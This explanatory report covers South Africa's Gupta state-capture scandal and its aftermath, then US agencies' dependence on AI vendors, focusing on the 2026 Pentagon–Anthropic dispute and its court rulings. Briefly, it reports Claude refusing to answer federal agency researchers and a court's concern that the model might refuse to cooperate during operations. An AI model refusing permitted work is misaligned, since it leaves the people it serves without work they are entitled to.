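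Unlike journalists, banks could see the money moving through Gupta companies' accounts. Between December 2015 and mid-2016, South Africa's four largest banks told Gupta companies that they would close these accounts. A bank could do this by giving reasonable notice, without proving a crime. But the law that requires banks to report suspicious transactions also forbids them to reveal that they have made a report, so the public had to guess why the banks were closing the accounts.

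The cabinet sent a group of ministers, led by the mining minister Mosebenzi Zwane, to question the banks. In September 2016 Zwane announced that the cabinet wanted a judicial inquiry into them, and Zuma's office disowned his statement the next day. Pravin Gordhan, then finance minister, refused to intervene and asked the High Court to confirm that he had no power to do so. He attached to his application a list of 72 suspicious-transaction reports on the Guptas and their companies, covering transactions worth R6.8 billion in total. Such a report records a bank's suspicion and doesn't prove a crime, but the list gave outsiders their first idea of how much the banks had seen.

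The Gupta family moved its business to the Johannesburg branch of India's state-owned Bank of Baroda. In May 2016, just after Tegeta bought the Koornfontein coal mine, about R280 million meant for repairing the mine's land went from First National Bank to that branch, according to Mail & Guardian's *Gupta-linked mine executives convicted of over R107.5m rehabilitation funds* (2026). The account closures made it harder for the network to do business, but it could continue because Bank of Baroda was willing to serve it.

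### The Public Protector's last weeks

Thuli Madonsela was South Africa's Public Protector, an ombudsman who investigates misconduct in government. The constitution limits the holder to a single seven-year term, so she had no need to please the president to win reappointment. Her term ended in October 2016.

An earlier case had strengthened her office. In 2014 she reported that the state had paid for "security upgrades" at Zuma's private home in Nkandla that included a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and an amphitheatre, and she told him to repay a reasonable part of the cost. He didn't, and Parliament set up two committees rather than make him pay. On 31 March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Public Protector's remedies are binding unless a court sets them aside. She had just received the first complaints about the Guptas, one of them from a Catholic priest.

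Madonsela interviewed Jonas and other witnesses and obtained the phone records that placed Des van Rooyen in Saxonwold. Zuma met her on 6 October but didn't answer her questions. She signed her report, *State of Capture*, on 14 October, at the very end of her term. If she had missed that deadline, her successor would have decided what to do with the investigation. Zuma and van Rooyen went to court to block the report's publication. Zuma dropped his case on 2 November, and the judges ordered the report's release the same day.

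She had run short of time and money, so on many points she offered "observations" instead of findings. She left the rest to a commission of inquiry, which Zuma was to appoint within 30 days. Because he was under investigation himself, she required the chief justice to choose the judge who would lead it.

### The leaked emails

Zuma asked the High Court to overturn this remedy, and the commission had to wait. Meanwhile, two people known publicly only as Stan and John had a hard drive with well over 100,000 emails from a Gupta computer company. Brian Currin, a human rights lawyer, helped them pass the data to the investigative centre amaBhungane and the news site Daily Maverick.

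The journalists planned to get both men safely out of the country and study the material before publishing. But other newspapers obtained some of the emails and ran the first stories on 28 May 2017, so amaBhungane and Daily Maverick had to hurry. The two sources' main protection was their anonymity.

Jonas and Maseko had described conversations, which the Guptas could deny. The emails included agreements, invoices and payment schedules that the participants had written for their own use. With these, reporters could connect a Transnet contract to a fee in Hong Kong or Dubai. The leaked files could have been forged or altered, so journalists compared the emails with other records, and the Commission later had experts examine the drives before using them.

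### Who would choose the judge

Zuma argued in court that the constitution lets only the president appoint a commission of inquiry, and that the Public Protector therefore could neither order him to appoint one nor let somebody else choose the judge. A full bench of the High Court in Pretoria rejected this on 13 December 2017. It held that the president must use his powers within the constitution, that the Public Protector's remedies bind him too, and that he couldn't pick the judge for an inquiry into his own conduct. It gave him 30 days to appoint the commission. Chief Justice Mogoeng Mogoeng chose Raymond Zondo, then his deputy, as the judge.

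Zuma appealed, which could have delayed the inquiry for many more months. But on 18 December the ANC elected Cyril Ramaphosa as its leader, by 179 votes out of about 4,700. Zuma set up the Commission in January 2018 despite his appeal, and resigned as president on 14 February, when his party was about to remove him. It is hard to say whether the court order would have been enough if 90 delegates had voted the other way.

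### The Commission's hearings

The Commission heard its first witness in August 2018 and more than 300 in total, most of them on live television. It could summon people and demand documents, including bank records, so its investigators could match the person who approved a contract with the accounts that received the money.

The inquiry took more than four years, although Madonsela had allowed 180 days, and it cost roughly R1 billion. Zondo repeatedly had to ask the High Court for more time. Zuma walked out in November 2020 and then ignored a Constitutional Court order to return. In June 2021 the court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for contempt. More than 350 people died in the riots that followed his imprisonment. He left prison on medical parole after about two months.

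The Commission could recommend prosecutions but couldn't convict anyone. For its first two years, its rules also limited what its staff could share with prosecutors. Ramaphosa relaxed them in July 2020.

### Why Parliament waited

Parliament had more formal power than any of the people who exposed the network. Its committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, and its members can remove a president by majority vote. It used very little of this power against the network before mid-2017. The Commission concluded that Parliament had failed in its duty of oversight.

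The ANC had a large majority, and voters chose between party lists, not individual candidates. The party chose and ranked the candidates on its list, and an MP it expelled lost her seat. An ANC MP who called for an inquiry into the Guptas therefore risked her job. Daily Maverick reported that former ANC members told the Commission of a climate of fear, in which colleagues discussed state capture and the leaked emails only in whispers, if at all.

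Opposition members asked for inquiries. After Jonas spoke out in March 2016, the Democratic Alliance, the largest opposition party, proposed a special committee on the Guptas' influence, but the ANC majority voted it down that September. In June 2017, after the leaks, a senior ANC parliamentarian told four committees to investigate, and one of them held public hearings on Eskom later that year. The committees had the same legal powers in 2017 as in 2013. Daily Maverick's *Zondo report spells out how Parliament failed us* reports that the Commission attributed the change in Parliament's response to the shifting balance of power inside the ANC.

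The campaign group OUTA argued in a 108-page affidavit that members of Parliament had "aided and abetted" the looters (*Parliament ignored state capture and failed South Africans*). That goes too far if it suggests that most of them knew about the payments, since the agreements with CSR were secret. Mantashe also had a point when he told the Commission that members owe their seats to voters who chose the party. But a committee needs only a serious suspicion to start an inquiry, and it can use a summons to get evidence it doesn't yet have.

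Delay added to the losses. The Waterkloof landing came eleven months before Transnet signed for the 1,064 locomotives. If a committee had openly investigated the family's business with the state in 2013, that might have made the next kickback too risky. The committee might have found little, because some of the worst agreements didn't exist yet, but CSR had already won the contract for 95 locomotives.

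The Commission wanted Parliament to consider electing some members from constituencies, and to protect members who defy their party. Parliament waited for the president's plan, so it began formal work on the Commission's report about five months after publication. *Progress Report* (Parliament of South Africa, 2023) counts 19 recommendations about Parliament's own procedures.

Six months after Zondo's final volume, the ANC's MPs still voted together to spare their leader, Ramaphosa, an inquiry. In late November 2022 an independent panel found that he might have violated the constitution over the theft of $580,000 from a sofa at his Phala Phala farm. On 13 December the ANC used its majority to vote down the panel's report. The Constitutional Court set that vote aside in May 2026, and an impeachment committee began work. On 25 November 2026 the Western Cape High Court ruled that the panel's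 report was unlawful, which ended the committee, though Daily Maverick's *Ramaphosa wins in court, but his political troubles linger* (2026) reported that the losing parties were preparing an appeal. The case doesn't show that Ramaphosa did anything wrong, and the central bank, the tax authorities and the Public Protector cleared him.

### People removed

Most people in the network lost their positions within a year of Ramaphosa being elected party leader. The government replaced Eskom's board in January 2018, and Anoj Singh and Matshela Koko resigned soon afterwards. Transnet dismissed Siyabonga Gama in October. Ramaphosa dismissed Tom Moyane from SARS in November, and Malusi Gigaba left the cabinet that month.

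Executives who lost their jobs at state companies could still enter politics. Zuma backed a new party, uMkhonto weSizwe, which won nearly 15 percent of the vote in 2024 and became the official opposition. Brian Molefe and Gama entered Parliament for it that August. Gigaba was already there for the ANC. Evidence about these men had been televised for years by then, so secrecy can't explain their return. Many of Zuma's supporters regarded the inquiry as a campaign against him.

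### Money recovered

By June 2025 the National Prosecuting Authority's Investigating Directorate Against Corruption (Idac) had helped obtain orders freezing R14.3 billion, and R8.2 billion had gone into the government's account for criminal assets. TimesLIVE's *SCA rules in state's favour in the Nulane case* (2025) reports these figures, which are the authority's own.

The R8.2 billion is about half of the R16.2 billion that Paul Holden traced to the Gupta network, but the two amounts don't cover the same cases, because the prosecutors' figure includes other corruption from the period. Foreign suppliers also paid large settlements, including the engineering group ABB, which worked on an Eskom power station. It is easier to get money from a supplier with a reputation to protect than from a shell company in Dubai. A frozen asset may also go back to its owner if the case fails.

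### Convictions and failed cases

South African law has no crime called state capture, so prosecutors have to prove a particular fraud, bribe or breach of the finance laws, with evidence against each accused person.

In October 2026, the High Court convicted two company directors, Ronica Ragavan and Pushpaveni Ugeshni Govender, along with Tegeta and two coal mines it had bought. The case was about money that mine owners must set aside to repair the land. When Tegeta took over the mines in April 2016, their two trust funds held about R1.7 billion. Govender became a trustee, and within weeks she and Ragavan had signed a transfer of R7.5 million from one trust, which went towards paying a mining contractor. The other trust pledged R170 million to the Bank of Baroda as security for a loan. The bank received written promises that the loan would pay only for repairing land. It lent R100 million,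 which passed through several accounts in two days, and none of it was spent on repairs.

The mining department had approved the use of the second fund on three conditions, but the conditions were missing from the copy of its letter that the bank received. The judge acquitted the former official Joel Raphela on all counts. The Citizen's *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing* (2026) reports that sentencing has moved to 21 April 2027, partly because Ragavan changed lawyers.

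Yakub Bhikhu was also convicted, after pleading guilty. He was the sole director of Homix, a company that moved about R66 million from Transnet through its accounts and sent money abroad using false import papers. He evaded arrest for six years until police caught him at the Botswana border. In July 2025 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, five of them suspended, according to the NPA's *State capture accused pleads guilty* (2025). The court also ordered him to pay Transnet the R300,000 he had received for his role, less than half a percent of the Transnet money that passed through Homix.

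The Nulane case, Idac's first state capture trial, went much worse. The Free State agriculture department had paid Nulane R24.9 million for a feasibility study. Nulane belonged to Iqbal Sharma, who later chaired Transnet's committee on large purchases. Investigators found that Nulane paid the accounting firm Deloitte R1.5 million to do the study. Prosecutors allege that Nulane's only change to Deloitte's work was to add the name of a dairy company as the recommended partner (details from The Citizen's *Nulane corruption case revived*).

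In 2023 acting judge Nompumelo Gusha acquitted one of the accused and discharged the others before they had to present a defence, because she thought the state hadn't made a basic case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court of Appeal found that she had made many legal errors, called the result a failure of justice and allowed a new trial under a different judge. One appeal judge would have let the discharge of one of the accused, Ragavan, stand because he saw no evidence that could incriminate her.

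The accused then asked the Constitutional Court to intervene, but it refused. Prosecutors brought the case back to court in June 2026 (TimesLIVE, *Nulane R24.9m fraud case re-enrolled after SCA ruling*, 2026). The next step is a pre-trial conference on 20 January 2027, more than fifteen years after the contract.

The Transnet locomotive case involves far more money and more powerful people. In October 2025 Molefe, Singh, Gama and Thamsanqa Jiyane faced 17 charges, according to NPA (2025), and prosecutors later added Gigaba. By 30 January 2026, almost twelve years after Transnet signed the largest contract, all five had received their indictments. The court postponed the case to 19 February so that the High Court in Johannesburg could take it over.

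Eskom's former managers have had one clear success in court. In November 2023 a magistrate struck a corruption case against Koko and others off the roll because the prosecution had taken too long. Prosecutors can charge them again because the ruling wasn't an acquittal.

### The extradition of Atul and Rajesh Gupta

The Gupta brothers left South Africa around the time Zuma lost power. In early 2022, Interpol issued red notices for Atul and Rajesh, asking police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest them. Police in Dubai arrested both that June, and South Africa sent its formal extradition request in July.

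A Dubai court refused to extradite the Gupta brothers on 13 February 2023. TRT World's *UAE court rejects South Africa's plea to extradite Gupta brothers* (2023) reported that South African officials were still asking for news that month and learned of the decision only on 6 April. The court held that the UAE could prosecute the money-laundering charge itself, and that South Africa had cancelled the arrest warrant for fraud. The brothers had left before anyone could appeal.

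Andrea Johnson, then head of Idac, told Parliament in June 2025 that South Africa had sent twelve diplomatic notes asking for an explanation and received no answer. She denied that her prosecutors were to blame. Khumalo reports in *NPA to revive Guptas' extradition attempts* that she planned new requests covering more cases, because the Emirates had only invited South Africa to resubmit papers they had already checked.

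The red notices were still active in September 2026, and the acting police minister said the brothers were believed to be in India. Daily Maverick's *SA's Gupta extradition flop now dulls UAE's shiny approach* (2026) adds that prosecutors were working with the authorities in both countries. The campaign group AfriForum (2026) complained in May that the public didn't know whether South Africa had filed any new request. Both brothers deny wrongdoing.

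### SARS, Transnet and Eskom after capture

SARS recovered faster than the state-owned companies. Nugent delivered his final report on SARS in December 2018, while Zondo's inquiry was still in its first months. A new commissioner, Edward Kieswetter, started in May 2019 and brought back a separate office for large companies and a unit for the illicit economy. SARS had mainly lost people and a sensible structure, and some of those people were still available.

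Transnet needed working locomotives and spare parts, but its dispute with the Chinese manufacturer delayed both. Its railways carried about 226 million tonnes of freight in 2017/18 but only about 150 million in 2022/23, about four years after Gama's dismissal. By 2024/25 they carried 160 million. Cable theft and floods also did great damage, so capture doesn't explain the whole decline.

Eskom's worst year of power cuts was 2023. The government agreed to take over or pay off up to R254 billion of its debt, and in the year to March 2025 Eskom made its first profit in eight years. Dan Marokane, one of the four executives the board suspended in 2015, has been its chief executive since March 2024. Making up for neglected maintenance takes an engineering company years, much longer than it takes a new board to replace a corrupt manager.

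Prosecutors have had a harder time than SARS. In July 2025 a provincial police chief, Nhlanhla Mkhwanazi, alleged that a criminal cartel had infiltrated the police, the courts and politics, and that there was a rogue element inside Idac. Johnson denied this but later acknowledged problems in the unit, and she resigned in 2026 while facing accusations herself. On one day that October, prosecutors lost an appeal in the case of VBS, a looted bank, and confirmed they had provisionally withdrawn charges against a former acting police chief. Neither case is about the Guptas, but The Citizen's *NPA dealt double blow as SCA rejects VBS appeal* (2026) describes delays in both that resemble those in the capture cases.

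### Which recommendations became law

The Commission wanted an independent agency with its own inspectors to fight corruption in procurement. The Public Procurement Act, which Ramaphosa signed in July 2024, instead puts the main regulator inside the Treasury. The Act also creates a single framework for all public bodies, including the state-owned companies, and a tribunal that can review disputed decisions, but its provisions take effect only on dates the president sets. The Treasury was a good place for a regulator under Gordhan but would have been a bad one under van Rooyen. An independent agency would have been less vulnerable to a single appointment.

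Two other changes went further. Under a law in force since April 2024, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. In August 2024, Idac became a permanent body with its own investigative powers. Ramaphosa had created its predecessor by proclamation, which a later president could have revoked.

Whistleblowers have gained much less. Zondo proposed protecting them from legal action and giving them a share of recovered money. An existing law shields employees from retaliation at work, but it provides no support for someone who never finds another job or has to hide. Athol Williams, who testified against Bain, left South Africa in November 2021 because he feared for his life. The justice department published proposals for a stronger law in 2023, but Parliament still hadn't passed one two years later.

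The Commission also wanted an independent body to screen candidates for the boards and top jobs of state-owned companies. None of these new laws stops ministers from choosing who gets these posts, although the network gained access to Transnet and Eskom mainly through such appointments.

### Whether the checks worked

Defenders of the constitution can point out that Zuma was removed from power lawfully and without violence. He couldn't dismiss the Public Protector who investigated him, judges stopped him from choosing his own investigator, and he went to prison for defying the highest court. In many captured states, the president would have replaced those judges before they could rule against him.

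Critics reply that the checks took effect only after the network had its contracts, and that chance played a large part. Jonas could have taken the money or kept quiet, Madonsela finished her report at the last moment, and a hard drive reached two people willing to risk their lives over it. The directors and the money launderer convicted so far rank well below the ministers and chief executives the Commission named.

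Both are right about different institutions. The network never controlled the courts, the large banks or the Public Protector, and these institutions did the most to expose it. Punishment depends on the police and prosecutors, whose leaders Zuma had been able to replace. The trials are also slow because complex fraud cases take years in most countries. But Nxasana left the prosecution service in 2015, and Idac's predecessor began work only in 2019. During those four years the Guptas moved money and left the country.

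## United States federal agencies and their AI vendors

After Transnet fell out with its Chinese locomotive supplier, it ran short of spare parts because it couldn't easily get them elsewhere. Transnet chose that supplier because of corruption, but a railway that had held an honest tender could have had the same problem. An agency has vendor dependence when it cannot replace a supplier, or work without it, at acceptable cost and speed.

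US federal agencies began to buy AI systems on a large scale in 2025, through deals they announced to the press. In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided to remove the AI company Anthropic as a supplier within six months, but the removal took more than seven.

### How an agency becomes dependent

Dependence often starts with a low price. An agency may need months and a formal competition to buy a $2 million product, but it can start using an almost free one much sooner. Staff then get used to the product, sometimes because their managers insist that they use it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who won't let his team bring him any work they haven't run through AI at least once. He wants them to learn a new skill, but only part of what they learn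 will carry over to other assistants.

Programmers meanwhile connect the assistant to the agency's records and build small tools around it. Each tool contains instructions tested on one model, and a different model may respond to them differently. The agency may also stop hiring people who could do the work themselves or judge whether a rival product would do it better. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier knows how hard it would be for the agency to leave.

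The public administration scholar Moynihan, in *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity*, describes three sources of lock-in: contracts that are expensive to break, "learned helplessness" among officials, and layers of technology that depend on each other. If a benefits office runs its case files on software that works only with one company's cloud, it can't replace the cloud without replacing the software. A government can swap contractors much more easily for simple services than for weapons or software, though Moynihan points out that economists usually assume contractors are interchangeable. He cites estimates that the federal government spends about $750 billion a year on procurement, roughly twice what it spends on its own employees.

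### Microsoft's free upgrades

In August 2021, months after the discovery that Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies, President Joe Biden asked technology executives to help improve the country's cyber defences. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to the government.

Renee Dudley of the news organisation ProPublica reported in November 2024 that, after the pledge, Microsoft gave agencies its more expensive security products free for a limited time and sent consultants to install them. Former Microsoft employees told her that the company expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because switching suppliers by then would be costly and troublesome. Many did, and competitors lost business. Legal experts told Dudley that the arrangement might have broken rules protecting competition.

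Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to meet an urgent government request for better security. The agencies needed better security and may have got it. But an agency that installs a product in an emergency, without comparing it with others, does not know what it would have paid if vendors had competed for the contract.

### AI for a dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced several similar deals in 2025. In August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered its model Claude for $1 to all three branches of government. Google followed with Gemini at $0.47 per agency through 2026. In September, Elon Musk's company xAI offered Grok at $0.42 for 18 months.

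Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that the $1 deals would lead agencies to adopt these tools faster and more widely, and that the government could come to rely on the two companies. She also cited research suggesting that federal workers who get AI tools often have to correct the tools' mistakes on top of their normal jobs.

Her warning was a forecast, and competition among the vendors works against it. Microsoft had offered free upgrades to products that agencies already used, whereas here four rivals made offers within two months. GSA also ran a service, USAi, that let agencies use models from several companies. An agency that tries all four rivals' products at these prices might learn enough to bargain well later, provided it doesn't build everything around the first one it likes. Google's and xAI's offers haven't ended yet, so it is still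 unknown what agencies will pay to renew them.

### Why a gift can pay for itself

An example with invented numbers shows how a supplier can profit from such an offer. An agency with 5,000 staff has used assistant A for a year for $1 in total. A's supplier now wants $40 per person per month, or $2.4 million a year. Assistant B does the same work for $25, or $1.5 million a year. Switching would save $900,000 a year, but the agency would first have to pay for the move.

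| One-off cost of switching to B | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining staff | 5,000 people × 4 hours × $60 | $1.2 million |
| Rebuilding and testing tools | 40 tools × $30,000 | $1.2 million |
| New security approval | | $0.3 million |
| Total | | $2.7 million |

The move would take three years to pay for itself (2.7 / 0.9), so an agency signing a two-year contract saves money by staying with A. A's supplier could charge up to $1.35 million a year more than B (2.7 / 2) before it became cheaper to leave. At that limit, the agency would pay $47.50 per person per month for a product no better than its $25 rival. The supplier gave up the $1.5 million it would have earned in the first year at B's price, and gained the chance to charge up to $2.7 million more than B over the next two years.

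The agency can change this result in advance. Suppose it had built its tools to work with any model, so that moving all 40 cost only $200,000. Switching would then cost $1.7 million, less than the extra $1.8 million it would pay to stay with A at $40 for two more years instead of using B, so it should switch. If it instead lets staff build another 40 tools around A, the cost of switching rises to $3.9 million.

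Switching AI vendors takes time as well as money. If an agency needs nine months to rebuild its tools, it can't credibly threaten to leave next week, however much it is willing to spend. The Pentagon faced this problem in 2026.

### Claude on classified networks

Most of the established facts about the dispute come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top secret work, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, versions of Claude that Anthropic made for national security customers.

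In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who later led the talks with Anthropic, told reporters that the department had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". Anthropic had been the first of the leading AI companies to put its tools into agencies that do classified work. Analysts whose classified network offered only Claude could not use the other companies' models on it, even though the Pentagon had agreements with them.

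Customers had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without a human making the decision.

The policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

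### The two refusals

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

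Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasons in emails to Michael. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be terrible. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to act lawfully wouldn't prevent them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

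The Pentagon held that elected officials and Congress, not a software company, decide what the military may do. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials could phone the company for permission if they needed an exception. This sounds alarming to a commander, even if the company meant it as a concession. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company didn't object to that use, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

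In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a weaker one for punishing the company.

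### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said he had many other vendors. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, and stop it from working with any other agency. Alternatively, he might force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to supply what it needs.

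Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

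A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He too said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following day.

Goodwin and Salem (2026) think, in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, that the six months suggest the ban had more to do with pressure on Anthropic than with security. If officials had feared sabotage, they would hardly have kept using the model in a war. But they may have had no choice, because an agency that distrusts a supplier it can't work without has to accept the risk until it finds a replacement.

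### Trying to cooperate on Mythos

After the ban, the government kept talking to Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

They didn't reach a deal, but in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. By late September Trump had met Amodei at the White House twice in one week, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC reporting.

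A court forced some of this softening. On 26 March Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's measures, so civilian agencies were no longer legally bound to avoid Claude. But she hadn't required anyone to buy it, and the interest in Mythos suggests that officials wanted Anthropic's latest technology whatever they thought of the company.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws against it. The first, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

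Judge Lin ruled on the first law on 27 August and sided with Anthropic on almost every point. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, claiming that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence didn't support this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. An improved version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using. Michael also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment.

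She also thought that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. Her argument works well if the concern is sabotage, because nobody would compel a suspected saboteur to supply the army. It works less well if the concern is dependence, because a customer has more reason to worry about a supplier it can't do without.

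The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took this second kind of worry seriously. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it heard the case, because it didn't want judges to manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The majority also held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter under this law.

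Part of their evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at a federal agency. Judge Lin had looked at what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Such a refusal can still matter in a war, because a soldier can't wait for a fix. But the Pentagon tests its own versions before using them, so it would have some chance to find such refusals.

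The judges also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. The majority in Washington saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which they attributed to the failed contract talks. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the breadth of their reasoning. It asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk.

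The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the 2018 Act as requiring malicious intent, which nobody had shown. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support of Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

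*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now both rulings stand, so Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts.

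### How agencies removed Claude

Many civilian agencies removed Claude within days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi on 27 February, and the government's personnel office blocked access the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. The Department of Homeland Security planned to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall.

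A few agencies had more work to do to stop using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It had already announced that it was disabling Claude, and it would have been more cautious to check dependencies first.

The Pentagon was much slower. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. On 10 September Michael said about 90 percent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October the department announced it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

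Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about when the Pentagon moved the Maven Smart System, the hardest part, off Claude. The software company Palantir runs Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to go through satellite images and drone footage, and Claude and other models helped them identify possible targets. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Former officials and contractors told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude until the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

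Michael had a reason to make the change look easy, and several of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously. Both accounts might be partly true if Palantir had added other models to Maven and some analysts kept choosing Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows these systems aren't "plug and play".

The difference between the Treasury's week and the Pentagon's seven months fits the invented example, where most of the cost of switching came from habits and tools built around one product. An employee who loses one chatbot can open another, but Claude was part of a Maven process that analysts relied on during a war, and its replacements needed approval for secret work. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil doesn't let staff build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the assistant to their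 inboxes. At home, Claude did in 20 minutes what took the official four hours on government systems. Adding the missing features would make GenAI.mil more useful, but also make its models harder to replace.

The Pentagon found new suppliers in OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael said that soldiers who used Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that Grok was much faster than both. His comparison is hardly neutral. The change probably left the department less dependent on any single model, but it also gave more business to Musk. Moynihan notes that the government already relied on him for space flights and satellite internet.

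### Finding Claude inside other companies' products

An agency that cancelled its contract with Anthropic could still be using Claude. Goodwin and Salem list three products containing it that were common across the government: Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, and Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service that gives customers access to models from several companies. The Pentagon had therefore bought much of its access to Claude from companies it did not want to remove.

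Contractors also had to search their own supply chains. A firm that writes maintenance manuals for the navy might never have dealt with Anthropic, but its editors could use Copilot and its translation agency a program that runs on Bedrock. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors to check whether anything they deliver contains Anthropic's technology and whether they or their subcontractors used it to do the work. Where a contract includes the ban, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" before declaring themselves free of the technology. They can usually keep using Claude for unrelated business.

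Goodwin and Salem add that nobody can reliably tell whether finished software was written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This makes a complete ban impossible to verify. The difficulty matters less for dependence on Anthropic, because finished software keeps running even if its owner loses access to Claude.

They also conclude that a single company can destabilise critical government functions. Judge Lin's findings suggest a narrower danger, at least for the models the Pentagon had already installed, since Anthropic couldn't access those. Anthropic could still refuse to sell the next version. That is real bargaining power because the best model changes every few months, but an agency would have time to respond.

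### An open quarrel

The dispute is good evidence of how long it takes to remove a supplier. It tells us little about hidden influence, because Anthropic put its two conditions in a contract and defended them in the *New York Times*. A company that wanted to exploit the Pentagon's dependence would more likely keep quiet, stay helpful and ask for a higher price at renewal, which would produce no court record.

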